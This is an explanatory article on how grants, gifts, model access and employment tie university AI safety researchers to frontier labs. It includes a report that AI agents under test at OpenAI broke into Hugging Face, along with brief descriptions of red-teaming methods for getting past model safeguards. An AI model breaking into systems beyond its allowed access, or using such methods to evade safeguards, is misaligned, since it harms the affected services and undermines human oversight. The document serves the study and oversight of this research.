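# Industry ties in university AI safety research: grants, gifts, dual appointments and departures

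## What are industry ties, and why do they matter in AI safety research?

An industry tie is any link through which a company gives a researcher money, equipment, access, employment or status. Such ties are common in medicine, engineering and computer science. They are more complicated in AI safety research because the companies that support the work also build the systems under study and decide who may look inside them.

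The companies that matter most here are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general AI models. These models handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. Universities now build few of the leading ones. Industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, as cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026).

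University safety researchers mostly examine what others have built. Some look for faults, for instance by trying to get a model to explain how to make a weapon. Others test the filters, refusals and monitoring that companies use as safeguards for their models. Alignment researchers study how to make a system pursue the goals people intend for it. Many academics also advise governments. The field extends beyond chatbots. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Partnership & Membership Program* (2026), a brochure for prospective corporate members, covers mathematical proofs about aircraft and self-driving cars as well as the failures of large language models.

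Most AI safety research reaches people who cannot check it. A minister who reads that a model's safeguards hold cannot rerun the tests, and may find out only after an accident that the tests were poor. The minister therefore has to decide whom to believe, and a professor with no stake in the company is easier to believe than the company's staff. Chesterman and Loy define academic authority as a capacity to produce and validate knowledge independently of political or commercial power. In an expert interview for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a non-profit research organisation doubted evidence from the labs because they have a business reason to make their models look robust.

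People who defend the companies' sincerity also rely on academics' apparent independence. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues against the suspicion that corporate warnings about AI are a marketing trick. Its first piece of evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without a company affiliation. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The argument depends on those academics being as independent of the companies as their affiliations suggest.

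The United Nations faced this problem in 2026 with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from academia, the private sector and elsewhere. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, as a co-chair. In July, Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argued that the panel's value comes from its independence and that the panel had not explained how it secures it. On 21 September the panel published its assessment of an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping the agents that time did not guarantee that people can control more capable ones. Four days later,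 *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" over the panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Those links give readers who dislike the panel's conclusion a reason to dismiss it, even though the links do not show that the panel misread the incident.

### The kinds of tie

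The table describes usual practice. Universities differ, above all on what researchers must disclose.

| Tie | What the company gives | What the company gets | Who normally knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Money without a contract for specific work or results | Thanks, a short report, goodwill | The university; readers, if papers acknowledge it |
| Sponsored research agreement | Money for a defined project | Technical reports, often an option to license inventions | The university's contracts office; readers, if papers acknowledge it |
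| In-kind support | Computing time, API credits (prepaid use of a model through a programming interface), data or staff help | Outside testing, and researchers who know its products | The lab; the university, if its gift rules cover the item |
| Affiliate programme | A yearly membership fee to a research centre | Contact with staff and students, recruiting, a visible link to the university | Anyone, where the centre publishes its members |
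| Dual appointment | A salaried post alongside the university one | A share of the professor's working time and standing | The university; usually the public, through staff web pages |
| Industry leave | A temporary job, often full-time | The professor's full attention for a while | The department that grants the leave |
| Consulting | Fees | Advice, usually in confidence | The department head; seldom the public |
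| Equity | Shares or options | An adviser who gains when the company does | The university, if its rules require a report; seldom the public |
| Board seat | A formal role, sometimes with pay or shares | Oversight, advice and credibility | Usually everyone, because companies announce it |

A company can fund university research through a gift or a sponsored research agreement. Boston University's *Gift or Sponsored Agreement?* classifies funding as a gift if the donor cannot take it back and expects nothing beyond recognition. It becomes a sponsored agreement if the project commits the university to a specific line of inquiry, with set deliverables or milestones. Under the University of Oregon's *Treatment of Gifts and Sponsored Projects at UO*, a donor receives at most an acknowledgement and a stewardship report, while a sponsor receives detailed technical and financial reports. Equipment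 and staff time can also count as gifts, and the University of Kansas' *Gift or sponsored project determinations* refers them to a separate policy.

Affiliate programmes fall between gifts and contracts. Members pay into a shared fund that supports several projects and get no intellectual property in return, according to Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs*. The Stanford Center for AI Safety charges members $50,000 to $300,000 a year, and its brochure offers them "direct influence on research direction", a pipeline of recruits, and an association with Stanford that signals to regulators that they are responsible. These ties are among the easiest for outsiders to find, because Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* requires each programme to publish its members, benefits and prices. The center's corporate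 members and sponsors include Accenture, Ford and Siemens, but no frontier lab.

Some ties run through a third party and fit none of the nine rows. For example, a billionaire invests in an AI company and also funds a charity that pays for research on that company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces such links among organisations that evaluate AI models, and asks whether having a non-profit as an intermediary really reduces the influence.

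### Conflicts, misconduct and the funding effect

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. Valid research is an example of a primary interest, while secondary interests include income, promotion and favours to friends. Academics often hear the term as an accusation, but a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest affects the person's judgment. Most secondary interests are respectable, and rules concentrate on money largely because it is easier to measure than ambition.

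This is why a researcher's record is a weak defence. Outsiders cannot see motives, and researchers may misjudge their own. The National Academies cite social science research suggesting that small gifts can sway decisions and that people can be influenced without knowing it. Conflict-of-interest rules also exist to maintain public confidence, which sound work alone may not do.

A conflict of commitment arises when outside work competes for the time and loyalty an academic owes the university, even if the work causes no bias. Northeastern University's *Faculty Outside Professional Activities* caps paid outside work at one day in a five-day week. Michigan State University's *Conflict of Commitment Policy* allows an average of four days a month, but lifts the limit for an approved dual appointment during unpaid leave. The University of Iowa asks professors to report weekday consulting before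 it starts but does not require them to disclose work done on unpaid leave, so a few hours of advice can involve more paperwork than a year working at a company.

Research misconduct is different from a conflict of interest. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research supported by the US Public Health Service, defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Its *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) repeats that honest error and differences of opinion do not count. A professor with a serious conflict of interest may never have committed misconduct, and fraud can occur in research that receives no company money.

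One remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, or stepping aside from a decision in which one has a stake. US law requires something close to this of scientists on federal advisory committees. They may not take part in a matter that could affect their own finances, their family's, or those of an organisation they serve, though officials can waive the rule and have often done so (Krimsky, 2010, *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*). Recusal suits discrete decisions such as a vote or a peer review, but it helps much less with a research programme, since a professor cannot step aside from choosing what to study.

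The funding effect is a statistical link between who pays for a study and what it concludes. Krimsky's *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) traces the idea to the mid-1980s, when social scientists compared company-funded drug studies with similar studies funded by public or non-profit money and found that outcomes correlated with the source of funding. Krimsky cites a comparable pattern in tobacco research, where scientists who acknowledged industry support typically reported that nicotine or smoking improved cognitive performance, while other researchers' findings were more evenly split.

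Industry funding can be linked to results that favor industry without anyone distorting their findings. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen, which it calls "industrial selection". From a varied pool of researchers, a company funds those whose methods and views already suit it, and doesn't interfere with their work. Those researchers publish more, win promotion and become editors and reviewers, which shifts the field toward their methods and views. Efforts to measure the effects of industry funding in AI are newer, and some, such as *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), study citations rather than conclusions.

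### One professor, five ties

Suppose Ruth Haddow, an invented professor, runs a small university group that looks for ways around AI safeguards. The head of safety at a frontier lab admires her papers and arranges a gift of $150,000. Nobody tells her what to study, but the money will run out in two years and she would like more, so she may begin to favour topics the donor would welcome. The lab may also have chosen her over a harsher critic, and she has no way of knowing whether it did.

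A year later the lab adds in-kind support, giving her API credits and early access to an unreleased model. Her papers improve, but they are harder to check because other groups cannot run the same experiments. She could have replaced the gift with a public grant, but no other funder can offer this model, and the lab can withdraw her access.

Then she starts consulting one day a week. In a meeting she learns of a flaw that the company has not announced, and her contract forbids her to mention it. That spring a parliamentary committee asks her whether the model is safe. She can answer truthfully and still leave out the flaw, which is the most important fact.

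The company pays part of her next fee in shares. A damaging finding might already have cost her future income, and now it could reduce the value of shares she owns. She also sits on a government panel that awards safety grants, and one applicant plans to investigate the company. She can recuse herself from that vote, but not from her own group's next paper, which is about the same company's safeguards.

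Haddow's last tie is a dual appointment, in which she splits her week evenly between the university and the company. One of her doctoral students has found a serious weakness in the company's newest model and wants to publish quickly. The student needs her advice, but her two employers have opposing interests in the decision. None of the earlier ties had put someone else's career at stake in this way. Haddow has not fabricated or copied anything, and a reader of her papers may know only about the gift.

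### The dispute over company ties

Critics argue that ties like Haddow's bias or silence the people who should be checking the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this argument about technology research in general, with most of their examples from social media. They argue that a company can do this without fraud, by funding agreeable researchers, giving data to some and refusing it to others, and leaving the rest wary of losing access if they publish something unwelcome. In one collaboration on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the independent observer described the arrangement as "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman adds that independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see an evaluator as free from undue influence, so an evaluator cannot simply declare it. These critics think a field that depends on companies for money and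 permission will tend to miss the findings that would hurt the companies most, even if everyone in it is honest.

Defenders of close ties answer that safety work on leading models is impossible, or irrelevant, without company access. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei argued in 2022 that studying the safety problems of frontier models requires frontier models. He was explaining why Anthropic should build them, but the reasoning also applies to professors, who may miss dangers that appear in the newest systems if they test only older or smaller ones. Companies also hold the records of how people use their products, and they employ many of the strongest researchers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, which no academic without ties to the company could have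 observed. On this view, a professor who refuses all ties protects their reputation but gives up the means to find anything out, as well as the chance to catch faults before release and press for repairs from the inside. Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede part of this argument, rejecting an absolute firewall because collaboration can provide data that academics could not otherwise get.

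## What does a company's gift or grant to a university lab buy?

A company that signs a sponsored research agreement buys a defined piece of work and usually some rights over the results. A gift carries no such rights, but the company still chooses who gets the money and usually the topic, and it can decline to give again. For small sums, professors and companies often prefer gifts because more of the money reaches the lab and there is less to negotiate.

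### From the company to the lab

Many gifts begin with a company's call for proposals. A professor sends in a few pages and a budget, and the company picks the winners. According to the University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards* (2026), a guide for professors who apply to Amazon, the company then emails the winner a gift letter, which the winner must not sign. The fundraising office reviews the letter, and an authorised person there signs it for the university. The money, less a fee that the university keeps, goes into a gift fund that the professor or the department already has. The professor does not fill in the form that starts a sponsored research project.

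A sponsored research agreement starts with a statement of work, which sets out what the lab will do, by when and at what cost. The university's sponsored projects office negotiates the contract with the company, including terms on who will own any inventions and what the company may see before publication. The lab then does the work and reports on it.

| | Gift | Sponsored research agreement |
|---|---|---|
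| What the lab owes | Thanks, and often a short account of how it used the money | The agreed work, with technical and financial reports |
| What the university charges | A fee, often 5 to 10 percent | Overhead, often more than half of the project's direct costs |
| Inventions | The company gets no rights | The company often gets a licence, an option on one, or joint ownership |
| Draft papers | The company has no right to see them | The company can usually review them, which may delay publication |
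| Unspent money | The university keeps it | The company may get it back |
| Renewal | A new gift, if the company wishes | A new or extended contract |
| Office that records it | Fundraising | Sponsored projects |

The right to review drafts matters most for safety research. Sponsors usually get it, according to National Academies guidance on research agreements, although university researchers must remain free to publish. Companies typically use the review to remove confidential information and file patents. Even a short delay for review can push publication of a paper about a model's flaw past the model's release.

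A gift cannot include the right to review draft publications. *Contract Accord 11* (2019), a guide from UIDP, a partnership of universities and companies, lists such review among the conditions that conflict with a gift, along with progress reports, detailed budgets and the return of unspent money. At the University of Maryland, a right to review papers alone makes the money a sponsored project, according to Holmes (2019), an assistant dean there.

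Universities classify a company's money by its terms, not by what the company calls it. Under the University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022), money always counts as a sponsored award if the funder gets intellectual property, if the funder directs how the university releases the results, or if the project involves testing the funder's proprietary materials, including software. Ruth Haddow, the invented professor in the previous section, accepted a gift from a frontier lab and later an unreleased model from the same lab. If she worked at the University of California and used the gift to test that model, the university would have to treat the money as a sponsored award. The lab could then ask for a right to review her papers, which it could not do with a gift.

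### What is left of $100,000

Overhead is the charge a university adds to a project for shared costs such as buildings, electricity and administrators. It explains much of the appeal of gifts, as the University of California, Berkeley's published rates show.

UC Berkeley takes 10.5 percent of a research gift, according to its policy *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006, last revised in 2021). The lab gets $89,500 of a $100,000 gift. Of the rest, $7,500 goes to the unit that administers the gift, $2,000 to central research offices and $1,000 to a fund for future research. Berkeley takes 5 percent of gifts for other purposes.

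Berkeley's overhead rate for on-campus research under a contract is 60.5 percent, according to the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025). The university adds this percentage to the direct costs, which are what the lab spends on salaries, travel and supplies. If the company will pay $100,000 in total, the direct costs can be at most $100,000 divided by 1.605, or about $62,300, and the other $37,700 is overhead. The lab would get about $27,200 more from the gift, an increase of 44 percent.

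The gap is smaller if the lab buys equipment, because the standard formula, set out in Concord University's *Facilities and Administrative Cost Rates*, excludes equipment from the overhead calculation. With $20,000 of equipment in the budget, the contract would leave the lab about $69,800. Berkeley's rate is not unusual. MIT's *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* sets a rate of 62 percent for most federally funded work on campus.

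A company that wants a contract cannot easily avoid overhead by refusing to pay it. *Office of Contracts and Grants*, guidance from the University of California's agriculture division (UC ANR), allows lower rates for some sponsors whose policies cap overhead, but generally not for businesses. That makes it tempting to call a contract a gift. The University of California forbids its employees to do this, and UIDP warns companies against it. When a company gives a gift, the university has to cover more of the shared costs from other income.

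### Why gifts are popular and hard to trace

Professors like gifts both for the larger sum and because gifts let them change direction, without asking the company to amend a contract, when an experiment fails. UIDP cautions companies that some professors may press for a gift because it gives them more freedom with the money.

A company that makes a gift avoids negotiation and may get a tax deduction. It also gets to know researchers it may want to hire or consult. The engineering school at the University of California, Los Angeles promotes this benefit in *An alternative to traditional sponsored research agreements*, which describes gifts as "an obligation-free method to engage with world-class faculty and talents". The donor can name a specific research topic, and the campus takes 6.5 percent.

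According to UIDP, gifts are usually a small fraction of what a company gives a university, because companies generally want something definite in return. A company that needs a particular result will pay for a contract instead.

Gifts leave fewer records than sponsored agreements, which have a contract that names the company and describes the work. The University of Washington asks departments not to open a new fund for each Amazon award, so the money sits with other gifts in an existing fund. Staff can tag it in the accounts, but those tags are of little use to a reader of the professor's papers. Some gifts also come through an intermediary. Google's application terms let it pay through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that makes grants on a donor's behalf, so the payment may not carry Google's name.

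Google and Amazon publish lists of the winners of their open competitions, but a gift that a company arranges privately, like Haddow's, may appear only in a paper's acknowledgements. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* relied mainly on acknowledgements and found company funding for 10 percent of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. The true share is probably higher, because the count misses any gift that the researchers did not mention.

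### The schemes open to safety researchers

An early example was *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme that OpenAI launched in late 2023 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The topics included how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and how to read a model's internal workings. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. If so, OpenAI paid for half or less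 of a scheme that it ran and got much of the credit for.

NextGenAI is larger, but researchers cannot just apply for it. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) announced $50 million in grants, computing and API access for a consortium with 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. The institutions joined by invitation, according to the University of Mississippi's *UM Joins International Collective to Advance AI in Education, Research* (2025). Most of the announced projects concern teaching, medicine or digitising libraries, though one includes work on aligning AI with human values in medical decisions. The terms can be fairly loose. The University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* describes grants for faculty and money for computing power that the university can buy from any provider.

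Open calls in 2025 and 2026 paid smaller sums, mostly for topics close to the companies' products. OpenAI ran two, announced in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) and *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). Google's *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security* covered safeguards and alignment among other subjects. The University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals* (2025) lists the sums for Amazon's awards, which had no separate AI safety topic, though their security and AI agent topics could include some safety work.

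| Scheme | Size of award | Who can apply | Who chooses | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mental health, December 2025 | $5,000 to $100,000 | Researchers at institutions, or people with significant mental health experience | An internal panel | Useful outputs such as datasets or tests; overhead allowed |
| OpenAI, teen development, September 2026 | Up to $1 million | Researchers at institutions, or people with relevant experience | An internal panel of experts and advisers | Interim and final reports; overhead at most 10 percent |
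| Google, privacy, safety and security, 2025 | Up to $100,000 | Professors | Google | Unrestricted gift for about a year; no overhead |
| Amazon Research Awards, autumn 2025 | Typically $70,000 to $80,000, plus cloud credits | Academic researchers | An internal panel | Unrestricted gift for one year; no overhead |

Competition for these grants can be intense. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications for the $2 million it set aside for mental health research. That money would fund 40 grants if they averaged $50,000.

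OpenAI's teen development grants are closer to contracts than to gifts. Recipients must accept whatever grant agreement OpenAI attaches, send a progress update in early 2027, and submit a final report on their methods, results and limitations. OpenAI encourages them to publish but does not require it. It is a good sign that proposals are scored partly on independence, meaning whether the results would be trustworthy even if they were bad for AI companies, but the panel that scores them works for OpenAI. The panel also scores proposals on how well they complement OpenAI's own research agenda, and may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT.

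Companies also fund individual researchers. Anthropic's fellows programme gives independent researchers funding, mentorship and computing power for work on alignment and security, and they typically publish the results, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's own fellowship for outside safety researchers runs from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Campus Technology also reports that Microsoft and Meta have expanded their academic grants, partnerships and residencies. Companies can also let others choose the recipients by paying into a pooled fund. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to one such fund, The Alignment Project, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

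### How unrestricted is an unrestricted gift?

"Unrestricted" is a fair description of the legal terms. Google asks applicants how they intend to share their data and code, but its *Application Companion* says gifts carry "no legal requirements once a project is selected for funding". A professor could publish a paper that embarrasses Google and still keep all the money. Google usually doesn't structure an award as a gift when it requires recipients to use a particular product, and those recipients normally have to release their software and models as open source.

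A company has most of its influence before it makes the gift. Google accepts proposals only on the topics it lists, and scores them partly on how well they fit its research interests. It chooses the winners at its sole discretion, and Amazon does not give unsuccessful applicants detailed reasons. A professor who thinks a different danger is more urgent has no way to argue for it. The industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe could happen at this stage without appearing in any contract.

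The research a company funds can closely fit its business. Amazon funds research that aligns with its "mission to advance customer-obsessed science". It publishes a testimonial in which one recipient, Aravind Srinivasan, credits the awards with helping a research group work on fairness in cloud services and efficiency in online advertising. MIT's *Proposal Template Attachment* (2023), for the research hub MIT runs with Amazon, asked applicants to explain how their work might benefit Amazon's customers. None of this makes the research bad. But although the 2025 Google call did invite studies of harmful uses of AI and of ways to strengthen safeguards, a company has little reason to list the questions it least wants answered.

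Recipients also get a contact inside the company. Google pairs each winner with one of its researchers, and Amazon encourages regular conversations about the project's progress. A good contact can save a lab months of work. The company may hear about results early, even if it has no right to review the paper.

The professor's need for further funding gives the company more leverage. An Amazon award generally pays for one or two graduate students or one postdoctoral researcher for a year. Amazon will not extend it, though the professor can apply again. A doctorate takes several years, so a professor who recruits a student with this money soon needs more, perhaps from the same donor. The donor may also lose interest in the field. Google offered gifts for AI safety in 2025, but its 2026 call for academic research awards covered only quantum computing.

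Recipients reply that small gifts let them pursue work that public funders reject or take too long to approve. The successful applications that Google publishes as models support the point about speed. One team wanted to survey young people about AI and wrote that federal funding was too slow for such a fast-moving subject. Another had redesigned a programming course around AI tools and had no money to pay graduate students to study the results that autumn. These applicants had reason to stress the shortcomings of other funders, since they were trying to persuade Google that its money would make a difference. Still, the second team's problem is easy to believe, because the course was about to start and a grant arriving a year later would have missed it.

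## What access to AI models do companies give academics, and on what terms?

Companies mostly give academics credits for models that any paying customer can use. A few researchers get more, such as summaries of how people use a product or a chance to test a model before release. The company decides who gets this access and can usually end it at any time.

### Why academics ask

Universities cannot build comparable models to study instead. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) compares purchases of the H100, then Nvidia's best AI chip. Harvard had bought 384, and Princeton announced that it would buy 300. In the same week Meta announced that it would buy 350,000, more than a thousand times as many as Princeton. An academic with any access to AI chips could typically use one to eight. These counts are two years old. In 2023 Google spent almost $200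 million on computing for one model, Gemini Ultra. Industry produced 51 notable models that year and universities 15, and by 2024 industry's share had reached the 90 percent that Chesterman and Loy cite.

Safety researchers rarely need to train a frontier model. They can do much of their work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can trace how it represents an idea, or retrain it to see whether it still refuses harmful requests. Other groups can repeat the experiment on an identical copy, and no company has to approve the paper.

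Open weights are less useful for answering questions about a particular company's product, because the download does not include the filters the company runs around its chatbot. Chesterman and Loy add that many firms release weights but withhold the training data, so a researcher may be unable to tell whether a model inferred a dangerous fact or was trained on it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists other things that only companies hold: logs of conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to shape a model's behaviour after its main training, and the results of internal tests.

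Strauss and colleagues found that only 6 percent of academic papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical use or misinformation. Academics' lack of data probably explains some of this, but it cannot explain all of it, because the companies have the data and their figure was 4 percent.

### From the chat window to the weights

Researchers classify access by how much of a model's internals they can see. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the whole model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds an "outside-the-box" category for access to training data, source code, logs and company documents.

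| Access | What the researcher can do | A safety question it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Type requests into the released product | Will the chatbot give weapons advice if someone asks in a rare language? |
| API credits | Send thousands of automated requests | How often does a known trick get past the safeguards? |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy further on the company's servers | Can a customer train the refusals away? |
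| Some internal states | See word probabilities or parts of the model's internal activity | How close did a model that refused come to answering? |
| Full internal access | Inspect and change the weights | Does the model have a dangerous ability that ordinary tests miss? |
| Usage data | Study logs, or summaries of them | How often do people rely on the model for medical decisions? |
| Pre-release model | Test a model before the public gets it | Should the company delay the release? |

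The depth of access given for pre-release testing varies. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators often get black-box access, little technical information and only days to test a model. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

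Shallow access makes a reassuring result hard to interpret. If a model fails to help with a cyberattack, it may lack the skill or be refusing to use it. Evaluators can find out which by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse. Limits on the number of requests can also leave a team with too few trials to draw a statistical conclusion. Charnock and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities may go undetected for such reasons.

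Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving more access. Researchers have used word probabilities to infer details of a model's design, and a leaked list of weaknesses in a model's filters would help attackers. Deeper access also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and interfaces that let researchers study some of a model's internals without receiving its weights, although some of the methods that offer more privacy are still too slow for large models. Security is a strong reason to withhold weights, but a much weaker reason to deny evaluators two more weeks with a model they are already testing.

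*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names two government institutes and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, as having had deeper access, but no universities. Some evaluators have since begun to work inside the companies, and professors can get similar access by taking a job there.

### The researcher access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both run schemes for outside safety research. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits for work on responsible deployment, risk and social effects (*Researcher Access Program FAQ*). Anthropic offers free credits for safety and alignment research and receives thousands of applications a month (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*). Neither scheme includes unreleased models. Google runs a broader programme and lists safety among the subjects it wants tests for (*Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*).

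The companies are more generous to scientists who use AI as a tool. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI promised free access for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. The program opened to 10,000 of them first and is part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Anthropic has made 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions available to scientists. Through AI for Science, it also offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, fifty times OpenAI's maximum for a safety project.

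| Programme | What it gives | Who qualifies | How the company chooses | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits for public models | Researchers at academic or research institutions, and research non-profits, in supported countries | Reviews every three months, for fit with OpenAI's priorities and signs of fraud | Credits expire after a year; OpenAI can suspend accounts |
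| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program | Free credits for standard models | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Reviews monthly | Anthropic can suspend or close accounts |
| Google, Gemini Academic Program | Credits and higher limits on use | Faculty, staff and doctoral students in supported countries | Reviews monthly | Google can remove access at its discretion |
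| Anthropic, AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Researchers in any science, outside a list of excluded countries that includes China and Russia | Scores applications and checks them for biological risks | Anthropic can cancel the programme at its discretion |

Credits save researchers money, but they give no access beyond what a richer lab could buy. The savings still matter to a doctoral student with no budget, and OpenAI says it especially wants applicants with few resources. As with cash grants, the company picks the topics, so a proposal to study a risk it considers unimportant is a weaker application. Applicants to OpenAI may also wait three months for the next review.

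Some conditions could embarrass researchers who criticize the company giving them access. Those who accept Anthropic's AI for Science credits must take part in the company's surveys and interviews. They also let it use their names and photographs in advertising, worldwide and permanently, where the law allows.

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to pre-release models, when the model on offer was o3-mini. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), researchers could use the model only for safety work and could not share their access. OpenAI could read their prompts to enforce the terms and could withdraw any feature without notice. The terms also banned attempts to extract OpenAI's technology, which might rule out studies that infer a model's design from its outputs. They did not require researchers to give OpenAI feedback or submit papers for approval.

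### How terms of service deter awkward findings

A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it to. Companies' usage policies generally forbid such requests, because someone who wants the weapon could send the same one. Anthropic can warn a user whom it merely suspects of breaking its policy, or slow, suspend or end that user's access. OpenAI tells participants in its access programme that the usual rules still apply to them.

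The publishing rules are vague too. OpenAI welcomes research on its models, including their weaknesses, in its *Sharing & publication policy*, which applicants to the access programme must read. But where a publication concerns security or misuse, OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". A professor about to publish a way round the safeguards cannot tell from this whether OpenAI will welcome the work or close their account.

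*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that this uncertainty leads some researchers to wait until somebody else has tried a method and kept their account. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Others choose milder attacks, or show their results only to close contacts. The paper cites a case, reported by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, in which researchers lost accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can also halt a researcher's other projects, even unrelated ones.

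Most of this evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Counting cases would be difficult because studies that researchers were afraid to start leave no record. Still, the fear is reasonable given what the terms allow, and it can deter research even if a company never punishes anyone.

### The safe-harbour proposal

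Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because losing an account could halt a doctoral student's thesis work even if the company had promised not to sue.

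To stop criminals from posing as researchers, the proposal would let trusted universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance. Companies could go on blocking everyone else. Alternatively, a company could keep its present system but give reasons for suspensions and offer a proper appeal. Outside vetting would also take some decisions away from the companies, which matters because Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes.

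The proposal would protect only tests of released models, and would not give anyone weights, logs or an unreleased system. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) adopted the idea and added requests for cheaper API access, faster appeals for researchers, and stable versions of models. Without stable versions, a company may change a model before a second team can repeat a test.

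The industry has made some progress on legal protection for researchers. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. It gives companies ready-made terms for authorising tests and protecting the people who run them, but these terms apply only where a company adopts them. According to CyberScoop, the standard builds on a US Justice Department decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research.

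The companies have become more willing to pay for outside tests than to promise that testers will keep their accounts. In its FAQ, OpenAI directs researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre, and lists no faster route for them. Anthropic has the same broad power to act on suspicion against professors as against any other user.

### Studying how people use the models

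Conversation logs are the hardest data to share, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, proposed letting users donate their own usage data and urged AI companies to try larger schemes for sharing such data. Anthropic tried one in 2026 with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. The company believes this produced the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

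Each group wrote a set of questions, such as what kind of help the user wanted, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. Software sorted the answers into categories, and the group received only a description of each category and the number of conversations in it, never the conversations themselves. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

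The contracts gave Anthropic four grounds for reviewing the work: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient to the company. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company asked the researchers to correct some descriptions of its method and left the conclusions to them. Anthropic also published the data that the groups received, so others can check the analysis.

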